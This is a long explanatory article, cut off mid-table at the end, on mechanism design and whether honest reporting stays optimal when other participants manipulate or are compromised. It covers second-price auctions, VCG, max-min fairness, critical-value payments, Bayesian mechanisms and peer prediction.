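# Whether honest reporting stays optimal when other participants manipulate or are compromised

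## What it means for an honest report to be optimal

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for making a joint decision when the participants hold the information needed to make it. For example, when an operator divides accelerator time among research projects, the best division depends on how much each project needs the time. Only the project's team knows that, and every team would like more than its share. Mechanism designers look for rules under which each participant still does best by telling the truth. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the field to papers that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published between 1960 and 1973. The best-known rules, Vickrey's auction and the more general mechanisms of Clarke and Groves, date from 1961 to 1973. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies the same problem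 among language-model agents whose own relevance reports determine which of them get one of a limited number of places.

Many of the standard guarantees assume that the other participants are truthful, or at least that they pursue their own gain. Some of them may instead lie at a loss, collude, or act under somebody else's control. Whether the truth is still an honest participant's best reply is then a separate question from whether that participant still gets a good outcome, and the answers can differ.

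### Reports, shares and prices

Take n participants. Participant i privately knows its type tᵢ, such as its value for a resource or its demand, and sends a report rᵢ, which may or may not equal tᵢ. An allocation mechanism is a fixed rule with two parts. The allocation rule x turns the full list of reports r into a division x(r), and the payment rule sets an amount pᵢ(r) that participant i pays, which may be zero. Utility is value minus payment, the form that Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, uses:

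uᵢ(r; t) = vᵢ(x(r); t) − pᵢ(r)

The reports r determine who gets what and who pays what, but the value of the result to each participant depends on the true types t. In the simplest case, called private values, vᵢ depends on tᵢ alone, so nobody else's information changes what the resource is worth to participant i.

Let r₋ᵢ be the reports of everyone except i. A report by i is a best response to r₋ᵢ if no other report would give i higher utility against r₋ᵢ. So an honest report can be a best response even if some lie would do equally well.

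Calling the rule "fixed" also assumes that the operator applies it as announced. *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (2020) points out that the literature normally ignores the designer's own strategic or malicious motives, and the definitions here do the same.

### One block of accelerator time, two pricing rules

Agents A, B and C all want the same block of accelerator time, which is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. If the operator gives it for free to whoever reports the highest value, all three gain by naming a huge number, and the reports carry no information.

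A first-price auction, which charges the winner its own bid, stops the wild exaggeration but gives bidders a new reason to misreport. If A honestly bids its value of 10 and wins, it pays 10 and gains nothing. It should bid less, and how much less depends on the other bidders. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid. The table shows what happens to A under four possible bids by B, with C always bidding 4 and ties going to A.

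| B's bid | A's best first-price bid | A's payoff from that bid | A's first-price payoff from bidding 10 | A's second-price payoff from bidding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | any bid below 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a first-price auction, A's best bid depends on B's bid. In a second-price auction, A can bid 10 in every row and earn exactly what a first-price bidder could earn only by knowing the highest rival bid in advance. These four rows don't prove the general case; the proof is in the next section.

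A first-price bidder who does not know the rival bids needs a theory of how the others will bid. Nisan works one out for two bidders, rescaled here so that values run from 0 to 10. Suppose B's value is equally likely to be anything in that range and B bids half of it. If A bids x, with x no higher than 5, A wins whenever B's value is at most 2x, which has probability x/5. A's expected payoff is therefore (x/5)(a − x), where a is A's value, and this is largest at x = a/2. So when B bids half its value, A's best response is to do the same, bidding 5 if its value is 10.

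That equilibrium can be rebuilt as a rule that makes honest reporting optimal. The operator does the halving, so the highest report wins and the winner pays half of what it reported. A bidder that expects a truthful rival with a uniformly distributed value now does best by reporting its own value exactly. This is an instance of the revelation principle, which Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) proves in the same way, by constructing a new mechanism that collects the types and plays each participant's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. The principle explains why theorists can restrict themselves to mechanisms that ask for types directly. The truthful version still relies on whatever the original equilibrium assumed about the other participants, so the claim that "truth is optimal" can be much stronger for one mechanism than for another.

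### Three conditions

The claim that a mechanism makes truth optimal has three standard meanings in the literature. Each is an inequality that must hold for every participant i, type tᵢ and alternative report rᵢ. The left side is the payoff from reporting the truth, and the right side is the payoff from the alternative.

| Condition | Inequality | What it requires of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proof | uᵢ(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ; t) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ; t), for all t₋ᵢ and all r₋ᵢ | Nothing. They may report anything the mechanism accepts. |
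| Ex post incentive compatible | uᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ; t) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, t₋ᵢ; t), for all t₋ᵢ | They may have any types, but they report them truthfully. |
| Bayesian incentive compatible | E[uᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ; t)] ≥ E[uᵢ(rᵢ, t₋ᵢ; t)], averaging over t₋ᵢ given tᵢ | They are truthful, and their types follow a known distribution. |

A strategy-proof mechanism meets all three conditions, and an ex post incentive compatible one is also Bayesian incentive compatible for any distribution. The converses fail, as the half-price rule illustrates. If A's value is 10 and B truthfully reports 2, A pays 5 and gains 5 by reporting 10. Had A reported 2 and won the tie, it would have paid 1 and gained 9, so the rule is not ex post incentive compatible. Truth is still A's best report on average because, over the whole range of values B might have, a low report loses A as much in blocks as it saves in price. This depends on B's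 reports following the predicted distribution. If an attacker controls B and makes it report 2 every time, A no longer loses blocks by reporting low, and the truth is not its best report even on average. If B always reports 8 instead, an agent whose value is 6 does better by reporting too high. Reporting 6 loses, while reporting 8 and winning the tie costs 4 and leaves a gain of 2.

With private values and a mechanism that accepts only reports some type could truthfully send, the ex post condition is equivalent to strategy-proofness. If A sees B bid 9, it cannot tell whether B is honest and has a value of 9 or is lying and has a value of 7. A doesn't need to know, because its own value and the price it faces are the same in both cases. Nisan gives the general result that, under private values, the two conditions differ only through actions that no type uses in equilibrium.

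The gap appears when one participant's information affects another's value. Suppose the block's value to A is the urgency of A's job, which A knows, plus the condition of the hardware, which only B has tested. B does not want the block. The operator gives it to A if A reports an urgency of at least 3, and charges A 3 plus whatever condition B reports. If B reports truthfully, A gains its urgency minus 3 from winning, so A should report truthfully whatever the condition is. B has nothing to gain from lying, so the rule is ex post incentive compatible. Now suppose A's urgency is 6 and the true condition is 1, but B reports a condition of 6. The block is worth 7 to A, and A pays 9. If A reports honestly, it loses 2, and it would have done better to report an urgency below 3 and go without the block.

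*Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) treats the ex post condition as the strongest one available when values are interdependent, because one agent's misreport can lead the auctioneer to overcharge another. Even that condition can be restrictive. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) describes a case with one buyer and one seller where the only mechanism that is ex post incentive compatible and never leaves either side with a loss is the one that never trades.

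Strategy-proofness is therefore a demanding requirement. Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024) note in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* that games seldom have a strategy that is a best reply to every possible deviation by faulty players. Mechanism design has an advantage over the rest of game theory here because the designer chooses the game.

### Strategic and compromised participants

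A strategic participant misreports when doing so raises its own payoff. A compromised participant, whether through a fault, malice or outside control, may report anything, including things that hurt both itself and others. Computer scientists call compromised participants Byzantine, after the Byzantine Generals Problem in distributed computing. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) defines a Byzantine participant as one about whom the analyst makes no assumptions. Assuming that every adversary is rational leaves out, among others, those who spend money simply to cause chaos.

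Reynouard and colleagues reserve "rational" for agents that maximise their direct payoff from the game, so a saboteur does not count as rational just because it values sabotage. "Strategic" has the same restricted sense here. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) lists some of what this definition excludes: players with unexpected utilities, faulty computers or networks, and players who misunderstand the game. A random fault has no payoff to write down, and although a malicious agent may have one, *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that outsiders usually cannot say what it is. An incentive condition depends on payoffs, so it cannot by itself guarantee how such a participant will report.

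Agents in distributed machine learning can have a strategic reason to misreport. They improve a shared model by applying gradients, which are corrections computed from their own data. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) analyses agents that jointly estimate an average while one of them multiplies its gradients by a factor a > 1. In the long run, that agent's squared error, measured against its own data, shrinks to (N/(a + N − 1))² of its value under honest reporting, where N is the number of agents. With ten agents and a factor of 11, the error falls to a quarter, and the shared model fits the other agents worse. A payment rule that charges for this influence can remove the motive. Chen and Wang also count a firm as strategic if it adds noise to its gradients to spoil a competitor's model, because the firm gains in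 the market when the competitor loses. A hijacked agent could send the same noise without seeking any market gain. No charge would deter it, and the reports alone are not enough to distinguish it from the firm.

Under a strategy-proof rule, a strategic participant acting alone has no reason to lie. Anyone who still lies is colluding, mistaken, indifferent between the truth and some lie, or compromised, and honest reporting remains optimal against all of them. A Bayesian rule gives weaker protection than it seems to, because one compromised participant can change the best report of every strategic participant who knows about it, and they then lie too.

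A rule that protects the allocator against compromised reports can also make honest reporting suboptimal. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Byzantine Game Theory*, consider an organiser who picks people by self-reported skill when a known number of the candidates are impostors worth nothing. Suppose there is one place, and four candidates, one of them an impostor, report skills of 8, 7, 5 and 4. Picking the top report guarantees nothing, because that candidate may be the impostor. The best guarantee comes from a lottery over the first three candidates with probabilities 35/131, 40/131 and 56/131, which yields an expected skill of about 4.27 even in the worst case. The lottery favours lower reports among those three because a high claim does more damage when it is false. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer assume that everybody except the impostors is truthful, so they did not need to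 design the rule to make honesty optimal, and it does not do so. If the candidate with skill 8 claims only 7, the same formula raises that candidate's chance of selection from about 27 to about 29 per cent, so an honest candidate who wants the place would do better by understating their skill.

### Best reply and well-being

All three conditions compare the truth with other reports the same participant could have sent in the same circumstances. None compares those circumstances with better ones. In *Fault tolerance in large games*, Gradwohl and Reingold (2014) make the related point that Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is optimal given the others', offers no guarantee once some players are irrational or collude.

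Suppose that in the second-price auction B bids 9, although the block is worth only 7 to it. A should still bid its true value of 10, but its payoff falls from 3 to 1. B's payoff does not change, because B loses the auction either way. If B bids 12 instead, A gets nothing and B pays 10 for a block worth 7 to it. A strategic B would not do that, but a compromised B might. A's honest bid is a best response in both cases. A's payoff also cannot fall below zero, because a truthful bidder in this auction never pays more than the block is worth to it.

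The half-price rule has the opposite effect. With only A and B bidding, a truthful A gains 5 whether B reports its true value of 7 or is compromised and reports 2. B's lie doesn't reduce A's gain, but it makes honesty a mistake, because A could have gained 9 by also reporting 2.

Theorists use separate concepts for the two questions. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, requires each non-faulty player's strategy to remain a best response whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do, as long as their number stays within a fixed limit. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* defines immunity as the requirement that up to t deviating players leave nobody else worse off. The second-price auction meets Eliaz's requirement with any number of faulty bidders, but it is not immune, because B's bid of 9 leaves someone else worse off.

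## Rules under which other participants' lies do not change the best report

In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but someone else's bid sets the price. Several other allocation rules share this feature, including one that uses no money. Under all of these rules, reporting truthfully is a best response whether the other participants are honest, strategic or compromised.

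### The second-price auction

Let a be A's value for the block of accelerator time and m the highest bid among A's rivals. As before, ties go to A, so A wins with any bid of at least m and then pays m.

If m is below a, A gains a − m by winning. A pays m whatever the winning bid is, so an honest bid of a does as well as any other winning bid, and a bid below m forfeits the gain. If m is above a, A could win only by paying more than the block is worth, so A does best by losing and ending with zero, as an honest bid ensures. If m equals a, every bid leaves A with zero. An honest bid is therefore at least as good as any other for every m, which makes honest bidding a dominant strategy.

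Other bids sometimes do as well as a truthful bid, but each does worse for some values of m. A bid of 8 loses a profitable block when m is 9, and a bid of 12 wins at a loss when m is 11. An agent that does not know m should therefore bid its value.

The proof does not depend on how the rivals arrived at m. Suppose B honestly bids 7, while C, whose true value is 4, bids 9. A's honest bid of 10 earns 1, as it did when B bid 9 in the previous section, and no other bid earns more. If C bids 12 instead, A could win only by bidding at least 12 and would lose 2, so bidding 10 is still optimal. The proof assumes that m does not depend on A's bid, which can fail if a rival sees A's bid before choosing its own.

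### VCG

The VCG mechanism extends this reasoning to decisions with any number of possible outcomes. Each participant reports what every possible division x is worth to it. Write rᵢ(x) for the value that participant i reports, and R₋ᵢ(x) for the sum of the values that all the others report. The operator chooses the division x* with the highest reported total, rᵢ(x) + R₋ᵢ(x), and charges participant i

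pᵢ = [maximum over x of R₋ᵢ(x)] − R₋ᵢ(x*)

The first term is the most that the others could have had, by their own reports, if i had stayed away. The second is what they have with i present. Subtracting this payment from i's true value gives its utility:

uᵢ = vᵢ(x*) + R₋ᵢ(x*) − [maximum over x of R₋ᵢ(x)]

Participant i cannot influence the last term, so it wants the operator to choose the x that maximises vᵢ(x) + R₋ᵢ(x), its own true value plus the others' reported values. If i reports truthfully, rᵢ equals vᵢ and the operator maximises that sum. A lie therefore cannot lead the operator to a better division for i. The sum uses the others' reports as sent, so this holds even if all of them are false.

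*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) proves this for a wider family of payments, in which any function of the others' reports can replace the last term. The second-price auction is the special case with one item. If A stayed away, B would get the block, which B reports as worth 7. With A present, the others get nothing, so A pays 7.

The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in which three people choose a meeting day. Alice values Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday at 0, 8 and 10, Bob at 3, 4 and 0, and Cory at 11, 7 and 6. Tuesday has the highest total, 19. Without Alice, the other two would have chosen Monday, which is worth 14 to them, while Tuesday is worth only 11. Alice therefore pays the difference, 3, and has a net gain of 5. If she reports that Tuesday is worth only 2 to her, she gets Wednesday, but she pays 8 and her net gain falls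 to 2.

The next table adds two lies by Cory, while Bob is truthful throughout. Each list of three numbers is for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, in that order.

| Cory's reported values | What Alice would pay for each day | What Alice would gain from each day | Day chosen if Alice is truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 7, 6 (the truth) | 0, 3, 8 | 0, 5, 2 | Tuesday |
| 20, 7, 6 | 0, 12, 17 | 0, −4, −7 | Monday |
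| 11, 7, 15 | 1, 4, 0 | −1, 4, 10 | Wednesday |

Cory's first lie hurts Alice and the second helps her, but in every row her truthful report gets her the day with the largest gain.

### Choosing from a menu

Bob's and Cory's reports fix a price for each day, and Alice's report only selects a day from that list. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) describes strategy-proof rules in this way. The operator first uses the others' reports to find participant i's menu of possible outcomes, then uses i's report to pick i's favourite from the menu. The rule is strategy-proof because i cannot change the menu, and a truthful report gets i the best outcome on it.

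The converse also holds. As Novikov notes, a mechanism that asks for types directly is strategy-proof exactly when it works like this for every participant, which economists call the taxation principle. Suppose that two reports by A would get it the same block at different prices, with the others' reports unchanged. If A's honest report led to the higher price, A would send the other report instead, so the rule would not be strategy-proof. The price can therefore depend only on what A receives and what the others report. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces this argument back at least to work by Hammond in 1979. A truthful agent must also receive its favourite item on the menu, because otherwise it would send whichever report gets that item.

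This gives a quick way to check a proposed rule. The half-price rule from the previous section fails this check because A can change the price of the same block by changing its own report.

Congestion pricing fails for a similar reason. The operator announces a price per unit, agents reply with the quantities they want, and the operator adjusts the price until total demand fits the capacity. Gao, Zhao and Shen (2019), in *Network Utility Maximization based on Incentive Mechanism for Truthful Reporting*, show that the procedure guarantees honest replies from an agent only if the resource is oversupplied or the price is too high for that agent to buy anything. For example, suppose two agents share 10 units, and x units are worth 12x − x²/2 to each. If both reply honestly, the price settles at 7, and each agent buys 5 units and gains 12.5 after paying. If one of them replies as though the 12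 in its formula were a 10, the price settles at 6. That agent gets only 4 units but gains 16, because understating its demand lowered the price of every unit it buys.

A rule can offer each participant a menu even if its usual description doesn't show one. In serial dictatorship, participants choose in a fixed order, and each one's menu is whatever is left. The menus are harder to see in deferred acceptance, a common way to match applicants with institutions such as schools. Each applicant proposes to institutions in order of preference, and each institution keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest. To find one applicant's menu, Gonczarowski and colleagues run the procedure without that applicant and with the institutions proposing. The menu is every institution that prefers the missing applicant to the one it was matched with.

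Gonczarowski and colleagues also prove that no small change to the usual description of deferred acceptance would make the menu visible. Participants in strategy-proof mechanisms often make choices that can only hurt them, possibly because they don't recognise the mechanism as strategy-proof.

### Max-min fairness

Max-min fairness offers menus without prices. Each agent reports how many units it can use, and the operator fills requests from the smallest upward. Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness*, give the procedure for agents with unequal entitlements. With equal entitlements it runs as follows:

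1. Take the smallest request still waiting, and work out an equal share of the remaining capacity for each waiting agent.
2. If the request is below that share, grant it in full, subtract it from the capacity, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, give every waiting agent the equal share and stop.

Suppose the capacity is 12 units, and C can use 2, B can use 4 and A can use 10. The first equal share is 12/3 = 4, so C gets its 2 units. That leaves 10 units for two agents, a share of 5 each, so B gets its 4. A gets the remaining 6, which is less than it can use.

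Every agent's menu here has a simple form. Agent i can have any amount up to a cap cᵢ, and the others' requests alone determine the cap. With dⱼ for agent j's request, the cap is the solution of

cᵢ + (sum over all j ≠ i of the smaller of dⱼ and cᵢ) = capacity

The left side rises with cᵢ, so there is exactly one solution. This solution is the cap because the procedure gives each agent the smaller of its request and a common level. If i requests cᵢ or more, the equation implies that a level of cᵢ uses exactly the full capacity, so i gets cᵢ. If i requests less, a level of cᵢ would leave some capacity unused, so either the level is higher or everyone's request fits. In both cases, i gets what it requested.

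In the example, the caps are 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. If A asks for 20, it gets 6, and if it asks for 5, it gets 5, one fewer than it could have used. If B asks for 10, it gets 5 but can use only 4. An agent never gets more units it can use by asking for too much, and it may get fewer if it asks for too little. *Credit Fairness* (2026) uses the same comparison with a cap to prove strategy-proofness within each round of a repeated sharing scheme.

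Suppose C is compromised and asks for 10 units instead of 2. A's cap falls from 6 to 4, and A gets 4 units whether it asks for 10 or for 100. A's honest request is still a best response, although it receives less.

If the capacity were divided in proportion to requests, B would have to guess how much the others were exaggerating before choosing its own request. With honest requests of 10 from A, 4 from B and 2 from C, B would get only 3 units, and it could get the 4 it needs by asking for 6. If C falsely asked for 10, B would have to ask for 10 as well. A fixed split of 4 units each would also be strategy-proof, because it ignores the requests, but C would waste 2 units while A went short. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that max-min fairness avoids this waste and still leaves every truthful agent at least as well off as with its fixed share.

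The proof works only if units beyond an agent's demand are worthless to it. If B could sell or store a fifth unit, it would ask for 5. The agent must also know its demand, and Kandasamy and colleagues point out that teams sharing a computing cluster often don't. A team may know that it wants 95 per cent of its queries to finish on time without knowing how much hardware that takes. They propose that the operator learn the demands from feedback over many rounds, and they then use weaker versions of the guarantees, which hold with high probability or in the long run.

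The uniform rule is closely related and covers the case where extra units do harm and the operator has to hand out everything. Sprumont introduced it in 1991, and *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) describes it. Each agent has an ideal amount and likes an allocation less the further it is from that amount in either direction. The rule gives every agent either its ideal amount or a common amount, chosen so that the allocations add up to the total available, and it too is strategy-proof.

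The designer may have little choice of rule in such problems. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, studies how to divide a fixed total when limits on the possible divisions treat all agents alike. For two to six agents and a broad class of such limits, Chen proves that only the uniform gains rule is efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof.

### What is impossible without payments or restricted preferences

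Max-min fairness works without payments because it makes strong assumptions about what agents want. It assumes that A prefers more units up to its demand and does not care how B and C divide the rest. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard proved in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975, covers the case without such assumptions. Suppose participants may rank the outcomes in any order, there are no payments, and the rule uses no randomness and can produce at least three outcomes. Then every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one participant's ranking alone determines the result. The dictator's menu contains every outcome the rule can produce, while each other participant's menu contains only the outcome that the dictator's report selects.

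In the meeting example, if the operator picks the day with the highest total but charges nobody, Alice can report that Tuesday is worth 2 to her and get Wednesday, which she values at 10, instead of Tuesday, which she values at 8. Under VCG, she would pay 8 for Wednesday and only 3 for Tuesday, so the lie is unprofitable.

The theorem applies when participants must agree on one of three or more plans, may rank the plans in any order, and cannot pay each other. It does not apply to a choice between two outcomes, where a majority vote is strategy-proof because voting for the outcome you like less can never help you. It also does not rule out serial dictatorship for handing out separate items, since each participant cares only about the item it receives.

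Nisan and Ronen cite a 1979 theorem by Roberts, which shows that if participants may attach any values to the outcomes, the only strategy-proof mechanisms with payments are weighted versions of VCG. In these versions, the operator multiplies each participant's reported values by a fixed weight and may add a fixed bonus to some outcomes. An operator who wants strategy-proofness when preferences are unrestricted therefore has to meet VCG's requirements.

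### When VCG stops being truthful

VCG requires private values, because the proof treats vᵢ as a function that i can report in full. In the earlier hardware example, the block's value to A depended on something only B knew, so A could not report its value correctly unless B was honest.

Utility also has to be linear in money, so that each unit A pays lowers its utility by one unit. A budget limit can break this condition. If A values the block at 10 but has only 6 to spend, and B bids 7, then bidding 10 makes A win and owe 7, which it can't pay. Participants must also be indifferent to what the others pay. In the second-price auction, an agent that gains when A pays more has a reason to bid above its own value.

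Finally, the operator must find the division with the highest reported total, which is often impractical. When agents bid on bundles of items, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the numbers of agents and items grow. If the operator uses a quick approximation but keeps the VCG payment formula, honest reporting may no longer be an agent's best choice.

Suppose there are two blocks of accelerator time. A needs both and values the pair at 10. B needs only the first and values it at 7, and C needs only the second and values it at 4. The best division gives the blocks to B and C, for a total value of 11. The operator uses a greedy method instead of searching for the best division. It accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that still fits, and so on. It computes each agent's VCG payment from the greedy results with and without that agent. A always bids 10, and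 the table shows B's payoff for three possible reports by C.

| C's report | Greedy, B reports 7 (the truth) | Greedy, B reports 11 | Exact VCG, B reports 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the truth) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

If B and C both report honestly, the greedy method gives both blocks to A. If B reports 11 instead, the operator serves B and C, and B pays 10 − 4 = 6 and gains 1. But if C reports 0, the same lie makes B pay 10 for a block worth 7. B's best report therefore depends on C's report, which VCG was supposed to prevent. Under exact VCG, B earns at least as much by telling the truth as in either greedy column, in every row.

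When C is honest, B's lie raises the true total from 10 to 11. Nisan and Ronen observe that under VCG payments an agent has reason to lie only to help the algorithm find a better division. They therefore propose a "second chance" mechanism, in which agents report their true values and separately suggest other inputs for the algorithm to try. The operator uses a suggestion only if it improves the reported total. An agent then has no reason to lie in its own report, as long as it can suggest every lie it knows might help. This guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness because it depends on what the agent knows.

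Nisan and Ronen also show that the greedy example is typical. They call a bundle auction reasonable if an item that only one agent wants always goes to that agent. Any reasonable auction with VCG payments is either exactly optimal or not truthful. Their proof assumes that reported values can be arbitrarily large, and they leave open whether the result holds when values are bounded.

An operator can still save computation by restricting the possible divisions before seeing any reports and then finding the exact best among those. The VCG proof applies unchanged to this shorter list. In the example, the operator could decide in advance to give both blocks to a single agent. A would win and pay 7, and truthful reporting would be best for every agent, although the total would be 10 instead of 11.

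*GOSPAL* (Yadav, Chaporkar and Karandikar, 2019) uses a more flexible version for wireless networks, where neighbouring stations cannot use a channel at the same time because they interfere with each other. The mechanism sorts the stations at random, without looking at the bids, into groups whose members don't interfere with each other. For each possible order of the groups, it builds an allocation by including everyone in the first group, then adding members of later groups who don't interfere with stations already included. The operator picks the allocation with the highest total bid and computes VCG-style prices over this limited set of allocations. *GOSPAL* proves that the mechanism is strategy-proof, and in its simulations the total value comes close to the optimum.

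### Critical-value payments

A mechanism can also keep an approximate allocation rule and change the prices. This works when each agent wants one particular thing and the rule is monotone, meaning that raising a bid never turns a winner into a loser. Each winner then pays its critical value, the lowest bid that would still have won. The second-price proof applies again, with the critical value in place of the highest rival bid, because the others' reports fix a price and an agent is better off winning exactly when its value is above that price.

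The greedy method is monotone. If C reports 4 or 0, B wins only by outbidding A, so B's critical value is 10. If C reports 11, C takes the second block, A can no longer get both, and B's critical value is zero. With these payments, B should report 7 in all three cases. If B lied and reported 11 when C was honest, it would pay 10. The drawback of the greedy rule is that A still gets both blocks when everyone reports honestly, so the total stays at 10.

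*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) applies critical-value payments to an allocator that learns its acceptance rule. Tasks arrive one at a time, and each owner reports the task's value, its duration and the resources it needs. The provider must accept or reject each task immediately, without knowing what will arrive later. A neural network estimates how much total value the provider would gain or lose by accepting the task, given the capacity that later tasks might need. The provider accepts if the estimate is zero or higher.

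The network is monotone in everything an owner reports. A higher reported value can never cause a rejection, and a longer duration or a larger resource requirement can never cause an acceptance. An accepted owner pays the lowest value the network would have accepted for the same duration and requirements.

Suppose a task is worth 8 to its owner and its critical value is 5, so the owner gains 3 by reporting honestly. If the owner reports a different value, it either still pays 5 or has its task rejected. If it exaggerates the duration, the critical value may go up but cannot go down. If it understates the duration, the price might fall to 4, but the task will not finish in its allotted time, so the owner pays 4 and gets nothing. This last step assumes that an incomplete task has no value.

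Earlier owners' reports affect a new arrival only through the capacity already in use. An owner who exaggerated a task's duration may have raised the price for everyone who comes later, but those later owners still do best by reporting truthfully. Reports made after the new arrival's cannot matter, because the provider has already made an irrevocable decision.

The monotonicity comes from the network's design. The network combines the reported quantities using only positive weights, after reversing the scales for duration and resource requirements, and then takes smoothed maxima and minima, which preserve the direction of every effect. A separate part, without this restriction, handles time and current occupancy, which the arriving owner doesn't control. The guarantee therefore holds for any weights training produces. Dehghan and colleagues could even train the network to imitate an allocator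 that was not strategy-proof, because that allocator's incentives to misreport do not carry over to the deployed network.

To calculate payments, the mechanism searches numerically for the network's critical value, which has no simple formula. It uses arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds and stops once it has confined the value to a tiny interval. Rounding could still make a longer task slightly cheaper than a shorter one, which would reward exaggeration. The mechanism therefore adds a small surcharge that grows with duration and resource requirements, enough to keep the prices in the right order. It uses the resulting price as the acceptance threshold, so the allocation and the payment always agree.

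In a simulation with four resources, the learned allocator, a neural network, achieved 97.8 per cent of an upper bound on total value, compared with 93.8 per cent for an earlier strategy-proof learner with a linear rule and 89.0 per cent for first-come, first-served. In a small test with a single resource, the linear rule did better, reaching 99.2 per cent of the optimum compared with 94.2 per cent for the network.

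Dehghan and colleagues also searched for profitable lies in two networks without the full monotonicity constraint. At the worst point in training, they found profitable lies in 43 per cent of the situations they checked for a network with no constraint, and in 29 per cent for a network that was monotone only in value. After training, the same search found none in either network, but the unconstrained network by then accepted every feasible request and charged nothing. Such a search can also miss lies it doesn't try, whereas the proof for the fully monotone network covers every possible misreport of value, duration and requirements.

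The proof assumes that each owner deals with the provider only once and that the provider observes when the task arrives. An owner who could delay submitting a task until the machines were idle might get a lower price. Dehghan and colleagues leave that kind of misreport to future work.

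## Rules under which honesty pays only if enough others are honest

Many allocation problems have no acceptable strategy-proof rule. The operator may be unable to charge agents, a resource's value to one agent may depend on what another agent knows, or nobody may be able to check the reports. Designers then often settle for a rule under which reporting truthfully is a best response if the others are truthful too. Whether an honest agent can rely on such a rule depends on how likely the others are to be compromised and how much their lies can change the honest agent's payoff.

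### Bayesian mechanisms

Suppose an operator hands out T items one at a time to two agents, charges nothing, and must give each agent half of them. Each agent's value for each item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) shows that the obvious rule, giving each item to whoever reports the higher value, rewards lying. If both agents are honest, each collects a total value of about T/3. If one of them instead reports 1 for every item it values above one half and 0 for the rest, it gets the items it reported as 1, and its total rises to 3T/8.

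Yin and colleagues use a statistical check to deter lying. All agents' values come from the same distribution, so honest agents' reports should look alike in the long run. After each item, the operator compares the distribution of each agent's reports with that of everyone else's, and ends the whole allocation if the gap exceeds a threshold, which shrinks as reports accumulate. They prove that if the others are truthful, then with high probability an agent can gain by lying at most an amount that grows roughly as the square root of the number of items. An honest agent's total value grows in proportion to the number of items, so the possible gain from lying becomes negligible by comparison over a long allocation.

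The check does not identify which agent lied. Suppose T is 100,000, the operator accepts a 5 per cent chance of error, and B is compromised and reports 1 every time. B outbids an honest A for every item. Under the threshold formula, the operator stops after about 20,000 items, and A has received nothing. If A had also reported 1 every time, the two sets of reports would have matched and the operator would not have stopped. With ties broken at random, A would have received half the items, worth about 25,000. Honesty is therefore close to A's best policy only if B is honest too.

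### Auctions with interdependent values

In the earlier hardware example, an ex post incentive compatible rule failed because B, which did not want the block, lied about its condition. The same problem arises when a rival bidder has the missing information.

Let A and B each have a private signal about a block of accelerator time, sA and sB. The block is worth an agent's own signal plus half the other's. The operator gives it to the agent that reports the higher signal, with ties going to A, and charges 1.5 times the other agent's report. If B is truthful, A's gain from winning is

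sA + 0.5sB − 1.5sB = sA − sB

A therefore wants to win whenever its signal is at least as high as B's, and an honest report achieves this. The same reasoning applies to B, so the rule is ex post incentive compatible.

Let sA be 8 and sB be 2, and suppose B reports 7. An honest A wins and pays 10.5 for a block worth 9, so it would have done better to report less than 7 and lose. B can also cause the opposite mistake by understating its signal. If sA is 4, sB is 8 and B reports 5, an honest A loses the auction. If A had reported 5 and won the tie, it would have paid 7.5 for a block worth 8.

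The damage depends on how much the other agent's signal matters. Replace the half with a weight w, so that the price is (1 + w) times B's report rB. A's gain from winning is then

(sA − rB) − w(rB − sB)

An honest A wins whenever the first bracket is zero or more. Winning is a mistake only if the second term is larger, meaning that w times B's exaggeration exceeds the gap between A's signal and B's report. With w = 0 this is the second-price auction, where B's lie cannot mislead A. If w is small, lies cause mistakes only when A's signal is only slightly above B's report.

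### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to pay for reports that nobody can check. The operator asks several agents the same question and pays each according to how its answer compares with the others'. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents label images as cats or tigers. The two animals are equally common. Examining an image costs an agent 0.1 and lets it identify the animal correctly 90 per cent of the time. The operator pays each agent 1 if their labels agree and charges each 1 if they differ.

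If an agent sees a cat, an honest partner will report a cat with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Reporting honestly therefore earns the agent 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 on average, or 0.54 after the cost of looking. The first row of the table gives Han and colleagues' figures for an honest partner, and the other two rows apply the same payments to a compromised one.

| Partner's behaviour | Look and report honestly | Report "cat" without looking | Look and report the opposite |
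|---|---|---|---|
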